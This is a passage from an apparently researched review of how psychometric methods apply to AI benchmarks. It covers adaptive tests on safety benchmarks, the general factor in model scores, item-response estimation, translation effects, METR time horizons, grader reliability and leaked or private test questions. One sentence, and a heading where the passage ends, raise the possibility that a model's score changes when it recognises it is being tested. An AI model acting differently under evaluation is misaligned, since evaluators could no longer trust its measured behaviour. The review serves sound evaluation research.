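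Adaptive tests helped most when they were very short. With ten items, they estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and cost 97% to 99% less than the full benchmarks. With 25 items, the reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50 items, random selection was as accurate as adaptive selection or more accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

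Adaptive selection kept its advantage somewhat longer for a combined score from all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. Random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard improved the ranking more than any method of choosing items did, raising the correlation with the full ranking from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random items. An evaluator who can run 50 items per benchmark may therefore gain more from working out what belongs in a combined score than from adaptive testing. Evaluators can also use the same item curves to find unusual answer patterns, but neither this nor adaptive testing shows that the full benchmarks predict safe behaviour after release.

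### The dispute over a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance in their scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) looked for the same pattern in AI. The study started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names, which left 591. The models' scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's test scores, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance.

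Ilić and Gignac did not find the four separate human abilities to which they had assigned the tests: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The model with these four abilities failed to give a sensible solution. Besides the general factor, they found only one smaller factor, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. They note that their tests covered a narrower range than human intelligence tests, with no spatial tasks, which could have made the general factor look stronger.

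Other studies have since found strong general factors too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme statistical models, one with a single ability behind every item and one with a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark. Benchmark scores correlate too strongly for the second to be correct, but researchers still disagree about what the general factor represents.

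Ilić and Gignac called the general factor in AI benchmark scores "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai had argued in *Defining Intelligence* that intelligence means the capacity to complete novel goals, and that current ways of training and testing AI are likely to produce achievement or expertise instead. Correlations can't settle this, because a general factor would appear in either case. Students' scores in school subjects they have studied for years also correlate with one another. Tests on problems unlike anything in the training data would be more informative.

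Benchmark scores may also correlate without a single underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller elements. If each test used a random 80 of 100 unrelated skills, any two tests would share about 64 skills and correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though no general ability exists. Training a model on all kinds of text improves many skills at once, which could have a similar effect.

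*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines the simplest alternative explanation, that later models are better at everything. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, one dimension, the general factor, explained 90% of the variance. It still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark's scores, so release date accounts for only part of the general factor.

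The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. On four benchmarks, the share dropped from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish a change, as Krakauer acknowledges. A general factor also weakens when the models in a sample are similar in overall strength.

Krakauer also removed the general dimension and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this partly as evidence of trade-offs between kinds of skill. But the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the general dimension, so after its removal each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, and a high score on one benchmark must be offset by lower scores on others. If the five benchmarks have equal remaining variance, this constraint alone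 produces an average correlation of −0.25. Only departures from that figure, such as the correlation of 0.59 between advanced mathematics and graduate-level science, can be evidence about the models.

### Separating capability from model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 papers, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the hardest BIG-Bench tasks. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. Models' scores on this factor rose with their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

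Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two layers:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

converted score = loading × capability + error

The first equation applies to each of five capabilities, and the second adds up their contributions to each task. The weight w measures how strongly a capability depends on size. Two models of equal size have the same first term, so any difference in their capability comes from the remainder. The error term covers effects specific to one task, such as its answer format. Before fitting the equations, Kearns converted the scores to correct for guessing and turn the usual S-shaped relationship between size and accuracy into a straight line.

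In this model, three large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size. However, using the converted scores without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the conversion, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three new factors also rose with size, so they probably correlate with one another and could still reflect a general factor.

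Other results in the thesis suggest that size is only part of the explanation. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted the top fifth of scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a standard method that ignores measurement error, and 3.56 for size alone. The gap between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.64), but both did better than size alone on every task. A model's scores on other tasks therefore help predict its performance beyond what its size alone can.

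That information need not be about ability in any deeper sense, because the number of parameters is only a rough guide to training compute, as developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Kearns describes work by Ruan and colleagues (2024), who found that a few dimensions of benchmark performance rise with the logarithm of compute within each model family, but at different rates in different families. This suggests that compute drives much of the general factor, while data and training methods affect how much a given increase in compute raises scores. Compute could influence the general factor by raising ability.

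### Ability or by-product of the sample

A correlation between benchmarks depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose half the models are small and average 20% on each of two benchmarks, while the other half are large and average 80%. Within each half, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and are uncorrelated between the benchmarks. On each benchmark, the difference between the halves contributes 30² = 900 to the variance, and the differences within them contribute 100. The correlation across the whole sample is therefore 900/1000, or 0.9. The large models are better at both tasks, but despite the high correlation, knowing which of two large models scores higher on one benchmark doesn't help predict which will score higher on the other.

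Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis among models with similar compute and release dates, and in separate model families. If a factor reflects a real ability, the same benchmarks should load on it each time. Desai and colleagues split their models at October 2024 and got similar results for the 27 older and 26 newer ones. Krakauer found less stability. After he removed the general dimension, advanced mathematics and graduate-level science correlated 0.92 in one period and 0.13 in the next. These correlations are very uncertain because the periods included only eight and seven models.

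A factor could also reflect how much practice models have had with benchmark questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt trained every model on examples from each benchmark, and a single factor still dominated, which is evidence against this explanation. Compute and general ability remain possible explanations.

An experiment that changes one skill would be stronger evidence than any of these correlations. Researchers could train copies of one model on logic problems that contain no new facts, then give them reasoning and knowledge tests in several formats. If the reasoning scores rose in every format and the knowledge scores stayed the same, reasoning and knowledge would be separable abilities in that model, even though their benchmarks rank existing models in a similar order. If scores rose only in the format used in training, the training would have taught the format.

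## Evidence on whether item properties can be estimated from AI data

The three safety factors depend on item curves that Rivera and colleagues fitted to models' answers, and adaptive tests also depend on such curves. If the estimates of item difficulty and discrimination are wrong, a testing program chooses poor items and misinterprets the answers.

### Many items and few independent models

A large school exam produces thousands of answers to each question. Rivera and colleagues collected about a million answers in all, but at most 192 to any one item. The number per item matters more than the total, because each item has its own difficulty and discrimination, which are estimated almost entirely from the answers to that item. Adding items makes the ability estimates more precise but barely improves the item estimates. In simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters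 for Large Language Models*, errors in the item estimates shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving them takes four times as many models. Asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but does not increase N.

Many of the models are also relatives. Of Rivera and colleagues' 192 models, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen series. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but only 869 of them were distinct, and these came from just 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper treats the duplication as harmless for item estimates. That is true only if relatives answer an item no more alike than unrelated models of the same ability do. Survey statisticians have a formula for such clusters. If N models come in families of m, and the answers of two relatives correlate r after allowing for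 ability, the sample is worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models. With 1,000 models in 50 groups, m is 20. If r were 0.2, the sample would be worth about 208 independent models, and if r were 0.5, about 95.

Related models share response patterns. In the MMLU data that *Joint Estimation* analyses, models derived from Mistral stood apart on questions about government and politics. They received higher ability estimates than other models with the same average score because they did relatively well on the most discriminating items. If one family supplies many of the stronger models, an item could look discriminating only because it suits that family.

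### Items that look better than they are

Suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The two stronger models pass an item and the two weaker models fail it, so its difficulty is about 0. A program estimates the item's discrimination, a, by searching for the value that makes these four answers most probable.

| Discrimination (a) | Probability of the four answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
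| 2 | 48% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 99% |

When an item splits these four models perfectly by ability, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the item's discrimination grows without limit. If the two middle models swapped results, the estimate would drop to about 0.9. An ordinary item with a true discrimination of 1 would split the four models perfectly 26% of the time. With ten models at each ability level, this would happen about once in 700,000 tries.

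Such errors are especially harmful in adaptive tests, because an item's information rises with the square of its discrimination. If a program estimates an item's discrimination at 4 when it is really 1, it will count one answer as if it gave as much information as 16. It will also preferentially select the items with the most inflated estimates.

The usual remedy is regularization, which means adding a prior assumption about which values are plausible, so that only strong evidence produces an extreme estimate. For example, a prior might be centred on 1, with a 95% chance that the value lies between about 0.37 and 2.7. With this prior, the perfect split among four models gives an estimate of about 1.3. With ten models at each level, the same split gives about 3.8, because the prior has less influence when the sample is larger.

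Rivera and colleagues tested whether regularization helped by dividing their models into two random halves and fitting the curves to each half separately. They then picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without regularization, these items' estimated discrimination in the second half was on average only 28% of the first-half estimate on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With regularization, it was 68% and 76%. On AdvBench, the unregularized fit therefore overstated these items' information roughly thirteenfold, and the regularized fit roughly twofold.

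This check measures stability, not accuracy. A prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would produce a result of 100%, but it would also erase the differences between items the tester wants to use. Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most estimates unchanged. Their short tests provide better evidence. These tests used the regularized curves and, at least when very short, outperformed randomly chosen items on models left out of the fitting.

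### Fitting methods that disagree

Joint maximum likelihood fits the curves by estimating every ability and item property at once. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* rejects this method because each new model adds an unknown ability, so the item estimates remain biased however many models there are. But the bias comes from uncertainty about the abilities and should be small on a benchmark with thousands of items. Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical alternative, averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve.

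Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared marginal maximum likelihood with three other tools: Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values; variational inference, which approximates the same result faster; and a neural network. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three common item response models, so they knew the true values.

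In simulations covering 18,000 conditions, classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle large benchmarks could still give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few AI models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI benchmarks, where models tend to cluster by strength. The simulated answers fit the item response models exactly, so these failures came from estimation alone. Real answers that do not fit item response models would add further error.

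Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced the neural method in *Lost in Benchmarks?* and applied it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They estimated four properties of each item, including a ceiling on the chance of success, but gave no margins of error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds these margins. On a leaderboard of 12 models, the margins were so wide that only a small fraction of model pairs clearly differed in ability.

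The methods also disagree on real answers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 models on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. They fitted the curves both by variational inference and by finding the single most probable set of values. Under the Rasch model, which has no separate discriminations, the two methods' difficulty estimates correlated 0.93 on average. Under the two-parameter model, their discrimination estimates correlated only 0.13. Variational inference pushed the discriminations toward zero. The other method's estimates from random halves of the MGSM models correlated 0.61, so they are informative but imprecise.

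### The case for simpler curves

If discrimination is so hard to estimate, a tester with few models may do better with Rasch curves, which don't estimate it. According to Stanford University's textbook, these curves still fit AI benchmark data well.

With very few models, the Rasch curve may be the only one that can be fitted. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted both the Rasch and two-parameter curves to results from 15 models, well below the 200 test-takers that the paper gives as the classical minimum for the two-parameter curve. The Rasch fit succeeded. The two-parameter fit did not converge, and it produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1 on a scale where nearly everyone should lie between −3 and 3. A penalty had kept the discriminations (a) moderate, but the curve depends only on the product a(θ − b), where θ is ability and b is difficulty.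 The fitting program can therefore offset a smaller a by stretching all the abilities and difficulties. A prior on the abilities would have limited this.

The evidence is mixed when more AI models are tested. Rivera and colleagues chose two-parameter curves because a significance test rejected equal discriminations on all eight safety benchmarks. But the Rasch model did better on seven of them by BIC, a criterion that penalises each additional parameter. The significance test normally relies on having far more test-takers than parameters. Here the additional parameters outnumbered the AI models on every benchmark, so the test's result is less secure than it looks. Judged by a more lenient criterion, three-parameter curves improved the fit on only one benchmark. Four-parameter curves sometimes fit worse than three-parameter curves, which can't happen if the fitting program finds the best solution.

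Dhar and colleagues measured how much the extra parameters worsen model rankings in practice. They fitted curves to the results of 80% of the models, used the curves to pick the most informative half of the items, and ranked the remaining models on those items. The table gives the median correlation between this ranking and the same models' ranking on all the items in the same language.

| How they chose the items | MGSM | MMLU |
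|---|---|---|
| At random | about 0.96 | about 0.70 |
| Rasch curves | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Two-parameter curves | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Three-parameter curves | 0.95 | 0.69 |

On MMLU, item selection got worse with each added parameter, and with three parameters it was no better than random selection. On MGSM, no method did much better than random selection. The comparison somewhat favours the Rasch model, because the full ranking used plain accuracy, which also gives every item equal weight.

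*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fits Rasch curves to only 12 models, with up to 32 attempts at each item. Leaving out any one model hardly changed the difficulties, which correlated at least 0.97 on average with the original ones. But each new fit shared 11 models with the original, so 12 other models might still give different difficulties.

The paper also recommends checking the data before fitting. One check computes 4p(1 − p) for each item, where p is the item's success rate. The value is 1 when half the attempts succeed and 0 when all or none do. The average over the items should be at least 0.3, which is about the value for an item with a success rate of 8% or 92%. A benchmark that fails this check has too many items that are very easy or very hard for the models in the sample.

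### The same items in other languages

Even well-estimated item properties may hold only under the conditions in which the models took the test. Dhar and colleagues examined this by comparing translations of the same items. The same models answered every version, so any change in an item's relative difficulty came from the language. They looked for differential item functioning (DIF) in four steps:

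1. They estimated each item's Rasch difficulty separately in each language.
2. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages.
3. They shifted each language's scale until its anchors matched the English ones on average, which removed the overall difficulty of working in that language.
4. They tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English.

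Suppose the anchors are 1.2 units harder in Swahili than in English, and one question has a difficulty of −1 in English and 2 in Swahili. The question is 3 units harder in Swahili. The language as a whole accounts for 1.2 of those units, which leaves 1.8 units of DIF.

On average, 48.3% of the tested items on MGSM and 31.8% on MMLU showed differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. On MMLU, the share ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. These percentages exclude the anchors, which were the most stable items. If no anchor had DIF, about 36% of all MGSM items and 24% of all MMLU items would show it. The average shift was 1.14 units on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU, enough to turn many even chances of a correct answer into likely successes or failures.

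A common scale requires each item to keep the same difficulty wherever it appears. Suppose a tester uses English difficulties to score a model in another language, and the items' shifts in difficulty follow a bell curve around zero. An average shift of 1.14 in either direction then implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. On a 25-item Rasch test, the shifts would typically move the model's ability estimate by 1.4/√25, or about 0.3 units, in addition to a sampling error of at least 0.4. Calibrating the English items on more models would not reduce the error from these shifts. That error would be larger on a ten-item adaptive test, because the shifts would average out over fewer items.

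Anchors can introduce a different error. If clumsy translation made all of them harder, the method would underestimate the models' ability in the target language. Robitzsch's argument implies that researchers can't detect this error from the answers alone.

Translation changed the rankings of models less than it changed item properties. When Dhar and colleagues used one language's curves to choose MGSM items for another, the items ranked new models with a median correlation of about 0.95 or 0.96 with either kind of curve. On MMLU, the correlation was 0.88 with Rasch curves and 0.73 with three-parameter curves. Choosing items by their success rate worked as well as using the Rasch model on both benchmarks. A developer can therefore reuse a shortened mathematics test in another language to rank models, but should not assume that an ability score of 1 means the same in both languages. All the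 models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones with more training in Swahili or Telugu might show fewer shifts.

### Missing results and answer probabilities

Item response theory has a clearer advantage over average scores when systems have answered different items. Suppose system A has an ability of 2 and has taken only items of difficulty 1, while system B has an ability of −0.5 and has taken only items of difficulty −1.5. If discrimination is 1, each passes 73% of its items, so their average scores are the same despite the difference in ability.

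Kang (2026) simulated this problem in four settings in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, including tests of security software against different kinds of attack. When every system had taken every item, averages and item response theory both ranked the systems correctly. In the security setting, a third of the results were missing, and some products had faced mostly easy or mostly hard attacks. The ranking by averages correlated 0.81 with the true ranking, while the ranking by item response theory was correct. With 70% of results missing and a very wide range of difficulties, the correlation for averages fell to 0.24, but it never fell below 0.77 when results were missing at random. The correlation for item response theory was at least 0.993 in every condition.

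Kang generated the answers from two-parameter curves and then fitted curves of the same kind, so the simulation could not test whether that kind of curve is right. He also gave each system 100 to 1,000 attempts at each item, which made the success rates very precise, whereas most benchmarks record one attempt. The simulation used only 8 to 12 systems and 4 to 10 items, so it provides little evidence about estimating thousands of item properties from single answers. It does support correcting for difficulty when results are not missing at random. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a real but milder case in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where 11.2% of the results for 72 models are missing, and not at random.

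Testers can also get more information from each AI model by recording the probability it assigns to the correct option. A model that assigns 90% and one that assigns 40% may both choose the right answer, and the usual table records a 1 for each. In simulations in *Joint Estimation*, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) also uses the probabilities of the wrong options. Its method predicted new answers better than ordinary item response models did at every size of calibration sample. The advantage mattered most with few AI models, because the ordinary item response models then became unstable.

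The first result depends on three assumptions: the models are independent, probabilities vary less than right-or-wrong answers, and both have the same average for a given model and item. The third can easily fail, since a model that assigns 60% to the correct option on every question has an average probability of 60% but an accuracy of 100%. Among 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards, ability estimates from probabilities were generally lower than estimates from right-or-wrong answers. Converting the probabilities into choices removed much of the gap in accuracy. The method is least available for the strongest systems, because many commercial models don't provide these probabilities and models that reason before answering have no simple equivalent.

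### Difficulty in hours of human work

Item difficulty can also be estimated without calibrating items on a small set of models. The general-scales project does this with rubrics, and *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* trains a program to predict difficulty from a question's text. New questions then don't need to be calibrated, but the program is trained on earlier difficulty estimates and can reproduce their errors.

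METR uses the time that a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is an item response curve with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability. The steepness is a property of the model instead of the item, so researchers don't have to estimate thousands of item discriminations. If a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, it completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks.

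*David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

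Time is a quantity, so one horizon can meaningfully be twice as long as another. Michell's objection still applies to anyone who concludes that the model has twice the ability. The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI systems. That assumption can fail on individual tasks, since language models have made mistakes on questions that people answer in seconds.

METR's time horizons also contain estimation error, because METR has to estimate how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Some tasks had few attempts, and where nobody succeeded, METR used a rougher estimate. Including this uncertainty widened the margins of error on the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A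 systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a reported ten hours could be about four or 23.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon changes by that factor and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, those experts would have finished faster than typical ones, and the estimated horizons of the newest models would be too short, making progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

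METR can place a new model on its scale without comparing it with other models, which solves a problem that adaptive tests have with the strongest systems. But it needs people to attempt tasks long enough to challenge those systems. Each additional timing of a 27-hour task takes a skilled person several working days, so the estimates of human completion time are likely to be least precise for the tasks that matter most in evaluating the strongest systems.

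## Evidence on whether scores survive rewording, leaked questions and recognition of the test

A model's score depends partly on its ability, but it might also change if the tester rephrased the questions, if the model had not seen them in training, or if it had not recognised that it was being tested. People's scores can change for similar reasons. Psychometricians deal best with changes caused by the wording or the grader, because a tester can vary either one and measure the effect. Leaks and recognition are harder to vary on purpose.

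### Splitting the variance by source

Classical test theory puts all the error in a score into one term. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others set out in a 1972 book, separates the error by source. In an essay exam, for example, a student's mark depends partly on the topic and partly on who marks the essay. If every student writes on several topics and several examiners mark every essay, the exam board can calculate how much each source contributes to the error.

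The same design works for AI models. Suppose that two models take a benchmark in two phrasings.

| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Model B | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Average | 75 | 71 | 73 |

Model A and phrasing 1 each average 75, which is 2 points above the overall average of 73, so A would score 77 on phrasing 1 if the two effects simply added up. It scores 80. The other 3 points are an interaction, meaning that this phrasing suits this model in particular. Interactions can change a ranking, as they do here, where A leads by 10 points in one phrasing and trails by 2 in the other.

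With many models, the tester can express these effects as variances. Suppose that the variance between models is 25, the model-by-phrasing variance is 9, and the remaining error, which comes from the choice of items, is 2. The reliability of a comparison averaged over p phrasings is then

25 / (25 + 9/p + 2)

This gives 0.69 (25/36) with one phrasing and 0.87 (25/28.8) with five. The tester can also calculate how far apart two models' scores must be before error becomes an unlikely explanation. That gap is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). The 2 is needed because both scores contain error.

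| Design | Error variance | Reliability | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing | 9 + 2 = 11 | 0.69 | 9.2 points |
| One phrasing, twice as many items | 9 + 1 = 10 | 0.71 | 8.8 points |
| Five phrasings | 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 | 0.87 | 5.4 points |

Doubling the items hardly raises reliability, because the model-by-phrasing variance stays at 9 however many items share the phrasing. Even with unlimited items, reliability would be at most 25/34, or about 0.74.

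These figures apply to comparisons between models that took the same test. A company that requires a score of at least 80% also has to account for phrasings that are harder for every model. If the variance in overall difficulty between phrasings were 14, the reliability of a single-phrasing score for that purpose would be 25/50, or 0.5. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) recommends this stricter kind of reliability for fixed thresholds and for comparing results from studies that used different models as raters.

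### Repeated runs and phrasings

The simplest check is to repeat the same test. Zhuang and colleagues asked ChatGPT multiple-choice questions from MATH ten times each and found that the spread of its answers depended heavily on the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Newer models may be more consistent. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of benchmarks graded by language models, reports that stronger models varied less between runs.

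Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 papers and found that only about 17% to 20% stated whether the evaluation had run more than once. Repeated runs can also be misleading. In Anand's own experiment, 99.8% of the repeated requests at first returned exact copies of earlier answers, because the service that passed requests to the models was storing replies. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the models were perfectly consistent.

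Jo and Wilson found large effects of wording, but *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that the choice of prompt, including its interaction with the model, added little variance compared with other sources. Jo and Wilson reworded individual questions and scored the answers, while *Knowledge without Wisdom* compared three general prompting strategies and used the models as raters. Testers can't assume either result is typical, so they have to measure the effect of phrasing on the benchmark they are using.

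The phrasings must also ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method the same. If one version of a question asks for a bare answer and another asks for step-by-step reasoning, a gap between their scores may be a real difference in what the model can do under the two conditions. Testers who averaged the gap away as error would miss that difference.

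### Graders

Many benchmarks use open questions, such as a request for a travel plan, and another language model grades the answers. Anand applied generalizability theory to 350,000 such grades. The main design had 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each), nine graders and three repetitions, with grades from 0 to 5.

A grader may favour some systems over others, perhaps because it likes their style. With a single grader, this system-by-grader variance sets a ceiling on reliability that more questions can't raise:

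ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system-by-grader variance)

With one grader, the ceiling was 0.60 on MT-Bench, a set of open questions for chatbots, and between 0.71 and 0.79 on three other sets of questions. By the formula, the MT-Bench ceiling with two graders and unlimited questions would be 0.75.

These figures depend on which graders count as acceptable. Anand's nine graders included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current graders, the ceilings rose to between 0.80 and 0.93, and MT-Bench still had the lowest. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 on 30 MT-Bench questions took 25 graders from the wider group but five from the current group.

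Anand also calculated the smallest detectable gap between two systems, which was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on the four sets. The median improvement in 60 results from published papers was 0.28 points. This suggests that many claimed improvements are too small for the tests to detect, though the comparison may be too harsh. Papers often compare a model with a modified version of itself, and a grader that scores one higher for its style will probably do the same for the other, so part of the error would cancel.

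Having graders compare two systems' answers side by side and pick the better one raised the ceiling to 0.99, which helped more than adding graders. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Testers can cancel this bias by showing every pair in both orders.

Other studies confirm that graders matter, but they measure different things. In *CyclicJudge*, with one grader and one answer per question, differences in graders' overall strictness accounted for more than 94% of the error in a model's average MT-Bench score. This error cancels out when the same grader marks every model, but not when a developer compares its score with one from a paper that used another grader. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variance in scores to the grader, 1.2% to how the researchers prompted it, and 5.6% to the interaction between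 the two, so a prompt that improves one grader may not improve another. Most of the answers in that study were reference answers with scores close to the maximum, which left little room for prompts to make a difference.

### Leaked questions

Exam boards have always had to deal with candidates who have seen the questions. They lock papers away until the day of the exam and write new ones for the next sitting. Adaptive tests need more care because the board has to try out each item first and then has to reuse it. It therefore keeps a large pool of items and limits how often each one appears.

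Most AI benchmarks have no such protection. Their makers publish the questions and answers online, where developers collect training text. Zhuang and colleagues cite a finding that models generally do better on benchmarks released before the models' training data were collected than on later ones. Leaked questions would explain this, but so would a tendency for newer benchmarks to be harder.

Zhuang and colleagues propose looking for contamination with methods from human exams, such as checking whether a test-taker passes hard items but fails easy ones. For example, if two items have a discrimination of 1, no guessing, and difficulties of −2 and 2, a model at θ = 0 has an 88% chance of passing the easy item and a 12% chance of passing the hard one. It will pass the easy item and fail the hard one 78% of the time, and do the reverse only 1.4% of the time. Several such reversals in one model's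 answers would be very unlikely if the items' response curves were right, and a leak of the hard items would explain them.

Odd patterns of successes and failures can also have causes other than leaked questions. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, gave six benchmarks to sets of six models, with 20 attempts at each item, and looked for items on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. Their rule should flag no more than about 5% of items that work as intended. It flagged 4% to 8% of items on MATH, depending on the models, and 48% to 58% on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Hu and colleagues inspected flagged items and found faulty questions and scoring errors. An odd pattern on a benchmark like GPQA is therefore weak evidence that a particular model has seen the questions.

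Another sign is a raised guessing parameter, the floor of the item's curve. Suppose that 40% of weak models have memorised the answer to a question with four options and the rest guess. The memorisers always pass and a quarter of the guessers do, so the floor rises from 0.25 to

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55

Zhuang and colleagues tested this idea on MATH and two other benchmarks, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and RAFT (sorting texts into categories). They divided each benchmark in half and leaked one half by putting answers or hints into the prompt. The leaked items had significantly higher estimated guessing parameters on all three benchmarks.

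The experiment shows that the parameter responds to a blatant leak. If a question appears only once among billions of pages of training text, a model may memorise it poorly or not at all, so real contamination could have a much smaller effect. The parameter also describes the item rather than the test-taker, so it may show that many models have seen a question, but the estimate will hardly move if only one model in a hundred has. If mainly the strong models have memorised the answer, the curve may become steeper instead, making the leaked item look highly discriminating.

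If a whole benchmark has leaked, a model may look equally strong on every item, and by Robitzsch's argument this can't be distinguished from greater ability. Zhuang and colleagues suggest comparing the model's ability estimates on two benchmarks of similar tasks. A large gap would be suspicious if the model had certainly not seen one of them, so the method depends on a test having been kept secret.

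### Private and refreshed items

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a chapter on how benchmarks withstand gaming, distinguishes the questions on a test from the process that generates them. Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training on them, but the scores can still reveal information about them. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a model, each of which would answer 70% of all such questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, luck alone will raise the best score on a hidden test of 1,000 questions to about 73.6%. A developer who keeps building on the highest-scoring version gradually fits the model to the hidden questions without seeing them.

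The Ladder algorithm, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published in 2015, slows the leak of information about a hidden test through repeated submissions. The evaluator publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Most submissions bring no real improvement, so developers learn almost nothing about the test from them.

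Another method is to replace the questions regularly, as the benchmark LiveBench does, so that memorizing leaked questions doesn't help. But if every new set comes from the same process, developers can still study the old ones and train for that kind of question. A mathematics test that always draws on competition problems will reward practice at competition problems, even if no questions have leaked.

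The Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends that evaluators publish a description of the construct and some practice benchmarks, but keep the real questions and the process that generates them private. However, a developer who trains only for the practice benchmarks may produce a model that does well on little else.

Keeping test questions secret has drawbacks. Outside researchers have found many wrong answer keys in public benchmarks, but they can't check a secret test this way. They also can't judge whether its questions cover the construct or confirm that every developer got the same treatment. Replacing questions also makes scores from different months hard to compare, unless the evaluator calibrates the new items or repeats some of the old ones. And the questions may not stay secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's computers.

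### Recognising a test

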